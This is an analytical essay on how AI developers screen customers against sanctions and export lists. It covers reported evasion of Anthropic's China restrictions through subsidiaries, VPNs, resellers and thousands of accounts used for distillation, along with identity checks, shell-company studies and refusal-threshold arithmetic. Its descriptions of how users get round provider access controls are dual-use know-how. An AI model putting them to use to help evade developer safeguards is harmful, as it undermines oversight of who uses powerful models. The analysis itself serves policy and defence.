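| What the developer still needs to know | Whom the police arrest, and for what | Who funds the work and who else will use the account | What the founders did before, and whether clients have agreed to the tests | What the law allows, who supervises the force, and how it has used similar tools |

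The soil laboratory attracts the most warnings, though it may well be the safest of the four customers. The two police customers attract the fewest, although both want to use the model on people who have no say in it. This is partly because of which customers were chosen, since a Chinese laboratory could instead be working on missile guidance and a police force in Ohio could want help writing its newsletter. But the sources would return almost the same results for those customers, because hardly any of the results depend on what the customer plans to do.

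If the laboratory were in Iran instead, the developer would generally need a Treasury licence or exemption to provide the service, even for soil research. That requirement depends on the country, which doesn't make the danger any clearer.

The developer has to look beyond the lists for the information in the last row of the table. It could read court judgments against the Ohio force, any findings from Justice Department investigations of it, and the city's rules on surveillance. The startup's founders could show contracts from clients who want their websites tested. None of this is secret or especially hard to find, but someone has to decide to look for it, and nobody has a reason to when the screening software returns no matches.

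### "They were never meant to be complete"

A defender of the lists can answer that these omissions are not a fault. Officials put a party on a list when they have a reason and the evidence to restrict it, and they don't certify everyone else as safe. A list that tried to name every dangerous customer in the world would be full of mistakes, and the people wrongly named would spend years getting off it.

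This reply is right, and the government's own rules support it because they don't assume that unlisted customers are safe. The Treasury's 50 percent rule, Commerce's red flags and the State Department's advice on surveillance products all apply to unlisted customers. The November rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to check for direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries.

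But the reply also counts against any company that treats "no match" as clearance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of a developer's 10,000 applicants would misuse its model. The lists name ten of the applicants, five of whom are among the 50. A match is then very informative, since half of the listed applicants are dangerous, compared with one in 200 applicants overall. The absence of a match is barely informative at all. After the developer refuses the ten, 45 dangerous applicants remain among 9,990:

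45 ÷ 9,990 ≈ 0.45 percent

The risk from an average applicant was 0.5 percent before the check. Screening has removed a tenth of it.

Someone who thinks developers should do no more than follow the lists can accept this result, but then developers can't cite their list checks as evidence that their customers are safe.

The calculation doesn't mean that a developer should investigate all 9,990, most of whom want help with routine tasks such as spreadsheets. It can start with customers who have power over other people and those who want the model's most dangerous abilities. It can also change its software to record more than a green tick for "no match", so that reviewers can distinguish between results that mean different things. For a bank that has operated for 40 years, "no match" means that several governments have had time to list it and haven't. For the month-old startup it means almost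 nothing, and for the Ohio police force most of the sources could not have produced a match.

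## Subsidiaries, resellers and false identities

A developer can look into Bukit Lane's shareholders and clients because Bukit Lane applied under its real name. Many customers whom a developer would refuse are harder to identify because they work through a foreign office, buy from a middleman or open accounts under false names.

Access is **concealed** only if the customer hides something that would have made the developer refuse, such as where its users are or who owns it. When Tencent's Singapore subsidiary buys access from OpenAI under its own name, OpenAI knows who the customer is and has agreed to serve it, so this indirect purchase is not concealed. What a customer needs to conceal depends on the developer's rules. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore has no reason to hide its owner from OpenAI, but Anthropic would bar the company if it knew who owned it.

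### Ant and ByteDance

On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that staff at several Chinese companies were using Claude despite Anthropic's ban. Ant Financial, a payments company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, employees reached the accounts through Ant's internal network, which is connected to its entity in Singapore. The customer may have looked like a Singaporean business to Anthropic.

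ByteDance, which owns TikTok, did not provide accounts, but five employees said that in 2026 it began letting engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions. The engineers connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. Other companies gained access through foreign subsidiaries and cloud platforms, including Microsoft's Azure, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026), a summary on Investing.com.

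These arrangements reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law. The published accounts don't establish how many employees were involved, or what Ant told Anthropic about its owners. If Ant's Singapore entity applied under its own name, Anthropic missed a parent company it could have found with an ordinary search. If Ant hid the connection, even a careful reviewer might have missed it. ByteDance's engineers used personal subscriptions, so Anthropic had no company application to review.

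Anthropic responded by checking signs such as the time zone on a user's computer, and by targeting "transfer stations", which relay requests from China through accounts abroad. It told reporters that it works with partners to find and ban accounts that break its rules, according to Free Press Journal.

Anthropic had earlier tried a less visible method. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* describes hidden code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that could flag users who were in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic called it an experiment from March against account abuse and distillation, and said stronger safeguards had since replaced it. After reports of the code came out, Alibaba barred its employees from using Claude Code, which Anthropic officially didn't want them to use either.

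### Thousands of small accounts

The engineers at Ant and ByteDance seem to have wanted a coding assistant, whereas a distiller wants millions of answers and needs enough accounts to collect them without standing out.

Of the exchanges in the three campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026, it attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, less than 1 percent of the total. MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot's requests also covered data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, producing grades that can be used to train another model. It also asked for replacement answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer away from those subjects.

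Anthropic says it linked each campaign to a laboratory "with high confidence". An internet address alone may lead only to a reseller that serves many customers, so the request metadata that Anthropic matched to DeepSeek and Moonshot staff is stronger evidence. Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check those matches. The accusation against DeepSeek has some separate support. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways round its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' answers.

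According to Anthropic, people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for education, security research and startups. Developers have good reason to be generous to these customers, but they are hard to vet because a student may have no employer and a new company has no history. Anthropic said in February that it had strengthened verification for all three groups, which presumably also causes more delays for real students and founders.

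The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba began two months later. A news report on the website of Euronext, the stock exchange operator, gives its dates as 22 April to 5 June 2026, a period of 45 days. Spread over almost 25,000 accounts, its 28.8 million exchanges work out at about 26 a day for each account:

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 26

A programmer can get through that many before lunch.

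If Anthropic's figures are right, this campaign was larger than the three earlier ones combined, and it started after Anthropic had tightened its checks. The checks may still have helped, since the operators may have used other routes and Anthropic may have become better at finding accounts that belong together.

### Connections and passports

A user can get around a location check with a VPN, which changes where the connection appears to come from. The time zone set on the user's computer is a separate clue, but Singapore and Beijing keep the same time. The zone's name is more informative than the hour, though a Chinese engineer who has moved to Singapore may never have changed the setting. The developer can combine several such clues, but each additional one will also match some honest people who travel or have emigrated.

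EconoTimes reports that Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026, and that reselling access can prompt a check. The user photographs a physical government document and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, holds the images.

Anthropic's revised privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July, sets out these checks for its individual plans (Free, Pro and Max). The policy does not apply to the Team and Enterprise plans or to the API, according to *Claude Users Face Mandatory ID Verification* (2026) and Techzine. Anthropic's spokesman, Michael Aciman, said only a small subset of users would have to show documents. In SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), he describes the check as a way for people with flagged accounts to appeal instead of losing access outright.

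So the July policy could catch a ByteDance engineer with a personal subscription, but it left out corporate accounts like Ant's and the API access that transfer stations buy. Even the engineer might pass the identity check, because a passport shows a name, a face and a nationality but not who pays for the subscription. A reviewer could approve a ByteDance employee who has a Singaporean passport, and a nervous reviewer could easily refuse a Chinese citizen who works for a hospital in Toronto.

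Anthropic at first offered this verification only for individuals. Its *Identity verification on Claude* now also describes a check for organisations. The organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and its representative shows an identity document. The list of what to have ready does not include the owners' names, so Ant's Singapore entity could truthfully supply everything on it, and Anthropic would still have to look up the shareholders itself.

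Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000. These figures come from the company's IPO prospectus, which 袁 (2026) discusses in *Claude封号简史* ("A short history of Claude account bans") on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

Anthropic reversed about 11 percent of the bans that users appealed, and 0.4 percent of all bans. Neither number is the rate of false refusals, because honest users may give up without appealing, and people who broke the rules also appeal. A template for appeal letters was circulating on a Chinese forum as early as August 2024. The bans also cover every kind of violation, including many unrelated to location.

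One user in mainland China kept an account for more than a year. He had prepared for a ban over his location and at first wrote to Claude only in English. Anthropic closed the account because its system had concluded that he was under 18. He complained that he could have accepted a ban for being Chinese. Anthropic's rules did call for a ban, but it did not result from a country check.

### Another company in between

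Many businesses get access to a model through a cloud company or another reseller. The reseller typically signs up the customer, takes the payment and knows most about who the customer is, while the developer knows most about how its model normally behaves and what misuse looks like. Because each company has only part of this information, a subsidiary may get access even though either company would be worried if it had all of it.

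AI companies can use contracts to impose obligations on a reseller's customers. Anthropic's 2025 terms for customers of the reseller Carahsoft require them to follow its supported-regions policy and cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity. But Anthropic still needs a reason to ask about a particular customer. The reseller could help by giving Anthropic the names of the customer and its ultimate owner before the customer's first request to the model goes through.

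A transfer station has no such agreement. WIRED reporting in the University of Georgia's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes these services as a cottage industry. They buy API access outside China and redistribute it to startups and other professional users inside the country. People also trade individual accounts on shopping sites and messaging apps. In all these cases, the person who passed the developer's checks may be real, but someone else is using the model.

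The buyers go to this trouble because they think Claude is better. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab put Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones, with the clearest gap in coding. Demand for resold access will change as that gap changes.

Developers and cloud companies could catch more of these networks by sharing information, since a network that loses an account on one platform can move to another. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers. In its June letter to two senators, it asked Congress to clarify how antitrust law applies to such sharing, according to RANE (2026).

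### Buying a company with no owner's name

A developer checking who owns a corporate customer has to rely on other people's records. It can look in the public register where the company is incorporated, but the register may list only a nominee, who holds the shares or the directorship for someone else. To find the real, or beneficial, owner, an investigator often has to rely on the firm that set the company up.

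In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether company-formation agents and law firms ask customers to prove who they are. International rules call for such agents to identify their customers. In about 2010 and 2011, the researchers emailed 7,466 enquiries to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries, posing as 21 invented consultants who wanted to form a company, limit their taxes and liability, and keep the matter confidential. A reply counted as fully compliant only if it demanded a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID.

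The researchers varied the email and assigned the versions to firms at random, so differences in the replies should come from the wording and not from the firms. In the basic version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In another, the consultant came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. In a third, the sender was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, which official guidance treated as a warning sign for terrorist financing. Other versions mentioned the identification rules, mentioned both the rules and the penalties, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

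Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none at all. The table gives results for the international sample, which included few American firms. The last column, which the researchers call the "Dodgy Shopping Count," gives the average number of firms a customer would have to approach before one offered a company without asking about the customer's identity.

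| Version of the email | Offered a company with no ID | Demanded certified ID | No reply | Dodgy Shopping Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% | 11.5 |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% | 11.3 |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% | 18.5 |
| Mentions the rules | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% | 11.2 |
| Mentions the rules and penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% | 13.2 |
| Offers extra money | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% | 16.6 |

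The firms treated the Norwegian consultant and the one who looked corrupt almost the same. They were more careful with the one who looked like a terrorism risk, but someone with that profile could still expect an offer after 18 or 19 emails. One firm told such a customer that it could arrange anonymous incorporation "for an extra $25".

The results for the offer of extra money are mixed, so it's too strong to say that the firms could simply be bribed. Fewer firms demanded certified documents, a statistically significant drop. But the share willing to skip identification altogether also fell, though not by enough to rule out chance.

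Most of the firms that did not reply were not avoiding a suspicious customer. The researchers sent them a harmless message under a different name, asking only whether they were still in business, and more than 90 percent ignored that too. Their silence is therefore little evidence that the system works better than the replies suggest.

Firms in tax havens did better than firms in rich countries, with a count of 25.2 compared with 7.8. In a separate American sample, most firms never replied, but 41.5 percent of those that did asked for no identification.

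A repeat of the study in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of enquiries that led to an offer that required no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, while full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The researchers had searched for firms more thoroughly the second time, and the industry had changed, so the decline may not be real.

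Britain and the European Union had promoted public registers of beneficial owners. Findley and colleagues point out that these registers required owners to declare themselves but not to provide proof. The British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". A compliance officer would notice that entry, but an invented ordinary name would be much harder to spot.

### From company agents to AI developers

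The 22 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often OpenAI or Anthropic would admit a disguised customer. Company-formation agents and AI developers both earn money by accepting customers they don't know, but an agent's work is largely over once the company exists. A developer that hosts its model can keep monitoring customers after admitting them, and it has a commercial reason to stop any who copy its product. A customer refused by one agent can also try thousands of others, whereas only a few developers offer the most advanced models.

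The experiment is a better guide to resellers, since there are many of them and they may never see a request that looks wrong. A customer willing to shop around needs only one careless seller among a dozen. The researchers also never bought a company, so some agents might have asked for documents after making an offer.

A developer's customer can be one of these shell companies. The company could supply everything Anthropic asks an organisation to have ready: a legal name, an address, a registration number and a hired representative with a valid passport. If the agent never recorded the owner, the developer can't find the owner in the agent's files. To find out, the developer would have to ask the applicant for evidence of ownership, such as audited accounts or bank records, and treat a missing answer as a reason for lower limits or closer monitoring.

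### What evasion costs

Developers can reply that a check can be useful without stopping everyone. If evaders have to buy new accounts, pay a reseller and start again after every ban, fewer people will try, and those who do will get less access.

This is probably true of casual users. The WIRED report describes people in China using ChatGPT through VPNs, foreign phone numbers and foreign payment methods, while Anthropic often suspends people who take the same precautions. People who buy resold Claude accounts may lose them without warning.

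Added cost is less certain to stop a large company. If each convincing account cost $20 to set up (a made-up figure), the 25,000 accounts in the campaign attributed to Alibaba would have cost $500,000. If a new check doubled the price of an account and halved the number of exchanges each account could make before being banned, the same campaign would cost four times as much, or $2 million. That might deter a startup but is unlikely to deter a company of Alibaba's size.

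Raising the price of an account works against distillation and resale, which need many accounts, but does very little to stop someone who needs only a few dangerous answers. At the campaign's average of 1,152 exchanges per account, a secret police force that wanted 3,000 answers would need three accounts, which would cost $60 before the new check and $240 after it.

The prospectus gives some idea of how much gets through. 袁 reports that 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found in breach of its usage policy or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The figure covers breaches of every kind, so it doesn't measure Chinese demand, though 袁 thinks Chinese users account for a considerable part. It also excludes customers whose breaches Anthropic hasn't found. Anthropic had already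 earned the money by the time it found the breaches, so it has little incentive to look sooner.

The price of resold access would be a more useful measure of whether the checks work than the number of accounts Anthropic bans. Bans would increase if detection improved, but also if more people were evading it. If a new check makes evasion harder, the resale price should rise soon after the check begins, relative to both the official price and the resale price of access to a rival's model that had no new check.

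A developer could also test the check by requiring documents from a randomly chosen half of a group of flagged accounts, leaving the other half under ordinary monitoring, and comparing how much confirmed misuse followed in each. It would also have to count the honest customers who left. If the check reduced misuse by a tenth but led a third of the honest customers to give up, it might not be worth having.

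To estimate how many fraudulent accounts it misses, a developer could borrow a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose payment records expose 1,000 fraudulent accounts and traffic patterns expose 800, with 400 appearing in both groups. Traffic patterns have then caught 40 percent of the accounts that payment records found. If they catch 40 percent of all fraudulent accounts, the total is:

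800 ÷ 0.40 = 2,000

The two methods together found 1,400 accounts, so about 600 remain undetected. This estimate assumes that accounts that escape one method are no more likely than others to escape the second. Careful operators probably escape both, in which case more than 600 remain.

Outside researchers could test the checks on new customers more directly by repeating the *Global Shell Games* experiment on AI developers and their resellers, with the developers' consent. They would apply as invented companies with randomly assigned owners, countries and purposes, and record who got an account and what each seller asked for. Many of the invented companies should be harmless but have unusual paperwork, because otherwise a seller could get a perfect score by refusing every applicant that looked unusual.

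## What a developer should do when a list and its own evidence disagree

Bukit Lane has passed every name check. Then a newspaper in its client's country reports that the interior ministry used a trial version of the company's software to find four people who had criticised the police, then arrested them. That same week, the developer gets an application from a music teacher, also invented, who wants help with lesson plans. She is on the SDN List because her father is a minister in a sanctioned government.

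The newspaper gives the developer a reason to refuse Bukit Lane that the lists do not. The teacher is on a list, but nothing else suggests that she is dangerous. Under American law, the developer is largely free to choose whether to serve Bukit Lane, but it needs the Treasury's permission to serve the teacher.

### No match, but bad evidence

Many American export rules depend on what a seller knows about a buyer, as well as on whether the buyer is on a list. BIS defines knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. It infers that awareness when a seller consciously disregards facts it knows or deliberately avoids learning the facts.

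BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* says a seller should look for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper use, user or destination. If it finds none, it can normally rely on what the customer says. If it finds one, it has to ask questions. If the answers don't explain the red flag, the seller should either drop the deal or send BIS all the relevant information, usually in a licence application, and wait. A seller that goes ahead anyway risks a finding that it knew it was breaking the law.

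Most of the 29 red flags concern goods, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. Others also apply to AI, such as a customer being evasive about how it will use the product. Another covers a new customer whose managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. A month-old startup run by engineers from a listed laboratory would raise this red flag, even though it is too new to be on any list.

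Hidden ownership is another red flag. Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* (2025) explains that a seller would need a licence if it knew that a listed company owned part of a buyer but couldn't find out how much. The Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended this requirement, along with the rest of the Affiliates Rule, until 10 January 2027.

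BIS can treat what one employee knows as the knowledge of the whole company. If an analyst at an AI developer reads a customer's suspicious requests, that knowledge could count against the developer if its sales team later renews the account. The developer also can't avoid the problem by "self-blinding", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the product.

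The guidance dates from 1996, and it is less clear how it applies to a developer when nobody stores the customer's prompts. It is also unclear whether an automated flag that no employee has read counts as knowledge. But a developer that built a detector and told its staff to ignore the results would have trouble claiming that it didn't know.

BIS has begun to enforce the broader definition. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a settlement that depended on what an exporter had reason to know, not just what it knew, and calls this an escalation.

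A sanctions case from May 2026 shows how expensive it can be to check only names. OFAC (2026) describes how Adani Enterprises, an Indian conglomerate, bought liquefied petroleum gas from a Dubai trader that claimed to get it from Oman and Iraq. Adani checked the sellers, ships and ship operators against the SDN List and found no matches, but the gas came from Iran. The price was suspiciously low, the certificates of origin had illogical numbers, and the port named in the first shipment's papers had no facilities for exporting gas in that form. Adani learned at least four times that outsiders suspected the trader's cargoes were Iranian. It seems to have thought that competitors were behind the allegations, and did little more than review the shipping papers and accept the trader's assurances. Adani agreed to pay $275 million to settle the case, which covered 32 payments, worth about $192 million,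 made through American financial institutions.

If a Dubai reseller passes the name check, but its traffic stops on Iranian public holidays and another company warns that the reseller sells access in Iran, an AI developer can't rely on the name check.

However, Adani was liable because the gas really was Iranian. If it had come from Oman, ignoring the warnings would have been careless but not a breach of the Iran sanctions. The same limit applies to Bukit Lane. The newspaper report is evidence that the ministry jails its critics, not that anyone is about to break export law. That law mostly doesn't cover a hosted model's answers, so the developer could probably ignore the report without breaking an American export rule. The developer would have to reconsider if the ministry wanted to run the model on its own machines, because providing it would then mean exporting software.

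Sometimes the evidence against an unlisted customer comes from the government itself. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe "red flag" letters, in which BIS tells a company that one of its customers may have illegally passed on goods of the type the company sells. In "Project Guardian" requests, BIS asks companies and universities to watch for a particular party, refuse or at least suspend its orders, and contact an enforcement office. BIS draws on news reports and industry sources as well as government data, so a letter may rest on evidence the developer already has. Still, a developer that defers to governments on whom to exclude would struggle to justify ignoring such a letter just because the customer isn't on a public list.

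### How free a company is to refuse

A developer that is still worried about a customer after asking questions can decline the business, which BIS names as one of the two proper responses to an unexplained red flag. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) likewise says that a company may go ahead with an authorised transaction "consistent with their risk tolerance and internal policies", so a company that is allowed to deal with someone does not have to.

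Discrimination law restricts refusals based on a person's national origin, and a contract may restrict when the developer can cut off an existing customer. American antiboycott rules forbid companies from refusing business as part of certain foreign boycotts, such as the Arab League's boycott of Israel. None of these would stop the developer from refusing Bukit Lane because of the arrests.

### On the list, but apparently harmless

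The music teacher may be on the SDN List correctly even if she has never done anything wrong. OFAC lists some people for their conduct and others for their status, such as holding a government post or being closely related to someone already under sanctions. If a developer investigates her and finds that she only teaches music, it hasn't shown that the listing is a mistake, because OFAC may have listed her for her status.

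The developer still can't give the teacher an account based on that evidence. American sanctions law imposes **strict liability** in civil cases, so OFAC can penalise a company for a forbidden transaction even if the company didn't know it was forbidden. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) explains that the government typically has to show a wilful or knowing violation only in a criminal case. The developer therefore couldn't defend itself in a civil case by showing that it honestly believed the teacher was harmless, or even that it didn't know she was listed.

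However, OFAC cuts the base penalty by at least half for a company that reports its own violation. Adani didn't qualify, so its base penalty was the statutory maximum of about $384 million, twice the value of the payments. Voluntary disclosure would have reduced that to $192 million or less, before any other adjustments.

A developer can lawfully serve a listed person in some cases. Some transactions are exempt from sanctions. A general licence authorises a type of transaction for a whole class of people without an application, and a specific licence authorises a particular applicant's dealings. A developer that wanted to help the teacher would first look for an exemption or general licence, then apply for a specific licence if it found neither. Few companies would do that to sell one subscription. She would probably lose access because the paperwork would cost more than her subscription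 would bring in, not because anyone judged her dangerous. A developer could reduce this problem by asking OFAC for a broader licence, perhaps one covering ordinary educational use by people listed only for their family ties.

The teacher can also petition OFAC to remove her name. OFAC says it removes many listings each year, for example because someone has changed their behaviour or died, or because the basis for the sanction no longer exists. She has no bad behaviour to change, so her best chance may be for her father to leave office, which could remove the basis for her listing.

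If she only shares a name with someone on the list, a petition is the wrong remedy. OFAC suggests sending the company a copy of the search results and an official identity document that shows the differences. If the company has already frozen her money, she should apply for a licence to release it.

The developer has much more freedom if the match comes from another list. It can lawfully serve a company on the Section 1260H list through a hosted model, and probably one on the Entity List too, unless export law covers something the developer supplies. It then has to decide whether its own favourable evidence outweighs the listing.

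### When refusing someone breaks another country's law

On 2 May 2026 China's commerce ministry forbade compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries, which OFAC had put on the SDN List over Iranian oil. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) describes the order as covering Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies and foreign nationals in China. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* notes that the ministry didn't expressly say who must comply. An American developer has to refuse these refineries, but its Shanghai subsidiary could break Chinese law by carrying out the refusal.

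CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026) explains the rules behind the order, which date from 2021. A Chinese organisation affected by such foreign measures must report them to the ministry within 30 days. It can ask for an exemption from a blocking order, and the ministry has 30 days to decide. A Chinese company harmed when someone complies with the blocked sanctions can sue for its losses.

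Chinese companies have already sued over compliance with sanctions. According to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026), the Chinese state-controlled company Haiyue sent about $40 million through two American banks in July 2023 to pay a Hong Kong firm for oil. The banks never completed the transfers. OFAC listed the Hong Kong firm about seven months later, and the banks then told Haiyue that they had frozen the money or released it to OFAC. Haiyue, which isn't under American sanctions, has sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai, and both cases are pending.

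A decree gave the Chinese government broader powers in April 2026 to act against foreign organisations that help to enforce measures it considers improper. Under the decree, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* (2026), the government can freeze their assets in China, deny their staff visas, and stop Chinese companies from dealing with them or giving them data. A developer with no office in China could therefore face consequences too. The decree's known uses so far have concerned European subsidy investigations, most recently in August, according to CMS's *State Council Decree 835* (2026). But Morrison Foerster name AI as one of the sensitive sectors Chinese regulators have focused on.

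A developer may find it harder to defend a refusal in China if it is based on the developer's voluntary rules rather than on evidence of misuse. Since 2020, Chinese authorities have been able to penalise foreign companies that cut off supplies to Chinese businesses, or discriminate against them, without a commercial justification. Refusing a company because its parent is in Shanghai looks more like discrimination than refusing it because it used thousands of fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic says Alibaba did.

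The European Union adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996 to counter American sanctions. A developer with a European subsidiary should check whether the statute covers the sanctions in question before the subsidiary refuses anyone because of them.

None of these laws would excuse an American developer from American sanctions. Its servers, staff and most of its money are probably in the United States, so it will nearly always obey OFAC and accept the legal risk in other countries. It can reduce that risk by identifying likely conflicts between the laws in advance, and by not making a Chinese subsidiary responsible for refusing customers.

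### Ten thousand applicants

Where the law leaves the choice open, the developer has to combine the list with what it knows itself. Take 10,000 invented applicants, 100 of whom would misuse the model. A list names 30 of these misusers and 20 harmless applicants. A listed applicant therefore has a 60 percent chance of being a misuser. Being unlisted lowers the risk only from 1 percent to 0.7 percent:

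70 ÷ 9,950 ≈ 0.007

The developer also has a signal of its own, such as a payment card shared with accounts already under suspicion. It catches 80 percent of the misusers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, whether or not they are listed. It will flag 56 of the 70 unlisted misusers and about 99 of the 9,880 harmless unlisted applicants, so the chance that an unlisted but flagged applicant is a misuser is:

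56 ÷ (56 + 98.8) ≈ 36 percent

The same method gives the other rows of the table.

| Applicant | Misusers | Harmless | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed and flagged | 24 | 0.2 | 99% |
| Unlisted but flagged | 56 | 98.8 | 36% |
| Listed but not flagged | 6 | 19.8 | 23% |
| Neither listed nor flagged | 14 | 9,781.2 | 0.14% |

When the list and the signal disagree, the applicant is more likely harmless than not, but still far riskier than average. A developer that relied only on the list would put the risk from an unlisted, flagged applicant at 0.7 percent instead of 36 percent. One that relied only on its own signal would put the risk from a listed, unflagged applicant at 0.2 percent instead of 23 percent.

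A 36 percent chance may not meet the "high probability" standard in BIS's definition of knowledge, which sets no numerical threshold. But if the signal points to a possible breach of export law, it could still be a red flag that obliges the developer to ask questions.

### How much risk justifies a refusal

Whether to refuse someone with a 23 or 36 percent chance of misuse depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the applicant is a misuser, *C* the cost of a false clearance and *R* the cost of a false refusal. Admitting the applicant has an expected cost of *pC*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. Refusal is the better choice when:

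*pC* > (1 − *p*)*R*, or *p* > *R* ÷ (*R* + *C*)

If a false clearance is 20 times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8 percent, and the developer should refuse both the flagged applicant and the listed one. If a false clearance is only twice as bad, the threshold is 33 percent, and the developer should admit the listed applicant and refuse the flagged one. The flagged applicant's risk is only just above that threshold. If the signal wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of harmless applicants instead of 1 percent, that risk would fall to 32 percent, and the developer should admit both.

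The same evidence can justify refusing a listed company a model that finds security flaws while selling it a translation tool. The developer should also weigh harm to other people. If the ministry arrests more of its critics, they suffer most of the harm, whereas the developer bears part of the loss from refusing Bukit Lane because it misses a sale. A developer that considered only its own losses would therefore set the threshold for refusing too high.

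### When both sources rest on the same report

The calculation assumes that the signal and the list make their mistakes independently, which is false if both depend on the same newspaper investigation. Suppose the investigation led the government to list all 50 companies, and the developer flags every company the investigation named. The developer also flags others, and in total it still catches 80 of the 100 misusers and wrongly flags 99 harmless applicants.

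Every listed applicant is now flagged too, and the chance that one of them is a misuser stays at 60 percent instead of rising to 99 percent. The flag has added nothing. The number of misusers who escape both checks rises from 14 to 20. The risk from an unlisted but flagged applicant barely changes:

50 ÷ (50 + 79) ≈ 39 percent

Overlapping sources mislead a developer most when they agree, because the developer counts one report as two. The Pentagon based its case against Xiaomi on facts from the company's annual report. A compliance officer who read about the listing and then found the same facts in the annual report would have confirmed where the Pentagon got them, but would have gained no new evidence that Xiaomi was dangerous.

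The developer can often trace where its evidence came from. Its own payment records don't come from news reports, but a commercial database of risky companies may well draw on the same articles that officials read.

### What each approach would do

The table compares three ways of using the two sources on the 10,000 applicants, again assuming that the sources are independent. One unit of harm is the harm done by one false refusal.

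| Whom the developer refuses | Misusers admitted | Harmless applicants refused | Cost if a false clearance is 20 times as bad | Cost if it is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone listed | 70 | 20 | 1,420 | 160 |
| Everyone flagged | 20 | 99 | 499 | 139 |
| Everyone listed or flagged | 14 | 119 | 399 | 147 |

A developer does best to use both the list and its own signal when misuse would be very harmful, and its own signal alone when misuse would be only moderately harmful. This result depends partly on the numbers chosen for the example. If the signal caught only 20 percent of misusers, relying on it alone would admit 80 of the 100 misusers, more than the list would, and would also refuse more legitimate users. Developers don't publish how accurate their signals are, so an outsider can't tell which example is more realistic.

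A developer that only follows government lists would keep Bukit Lane as a customer. It would act on the newspaper report only if the report pointed to a breach of the law, though it could also pass the report to the government. It would refuse the teacher, but would serve a listed company wherever the restriction doesn't cover the developer's product. This policy is consistent, but in the example it leaves 70 of the 100 misusers with access.

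Country and ownership rules don't help with either disagreement. Bukit Lane's shareholder owns too little of it for the ownership rule to apply, and the ministry is in a supported country, so the country rule doesn't apply to it despite the arrests. The developer has to refuse a listed Chinese company however good its explanation, and the rules don't cover a listed company based elsewhere.

A developer that trusts its own evidence would restrict or suspend Bukit Lane's ministry project. With the listed company, its typical mistake would be to treat a few months of harmless requests as proof that the government was wrong. It should first ask what the company did to get on the list, and whether that conduct would show up in the company's requests at all. Harmless requests are good evidence against an accusation of distillation, but almost no evidence about whether the company also supplies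 a navy.

### A procedure for both cases

A developer could combine the better parts of these approaches in a fixed procedure. The law already requires some of the steps, and developers take others, but nobody seems to have adopted the whole sequence.

| Step | Law | Existing practice or voluntary guidance | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply legal bars first | Sanctions, embargoes and licence requirements | Name and ownership screening | |
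| Never treat a clean search as sufficient | A duty to resolve red flags under export law | Human rights due diligence | Extending the duty to all serious misuse |
| Limit access where that reduces the risk | Licence conditions | Different safeguards for different users | Using limits to settle disagreements between lists and evidence |
| Have someone outside sales review the case | | | An independent review body |
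| Write down the reasons | Reports to OFAC on blocked property and rejected transactions | Internal compliance records | Reasons for the customer |
| Allow an appeal | Petitions to the agency that made the list | Appeals against account bans | A reviewer who had no part in the decision |
| Screen again | Continuing liability under sanctions law | Repeated due diligence | Fixed review dates, including for refused customers |

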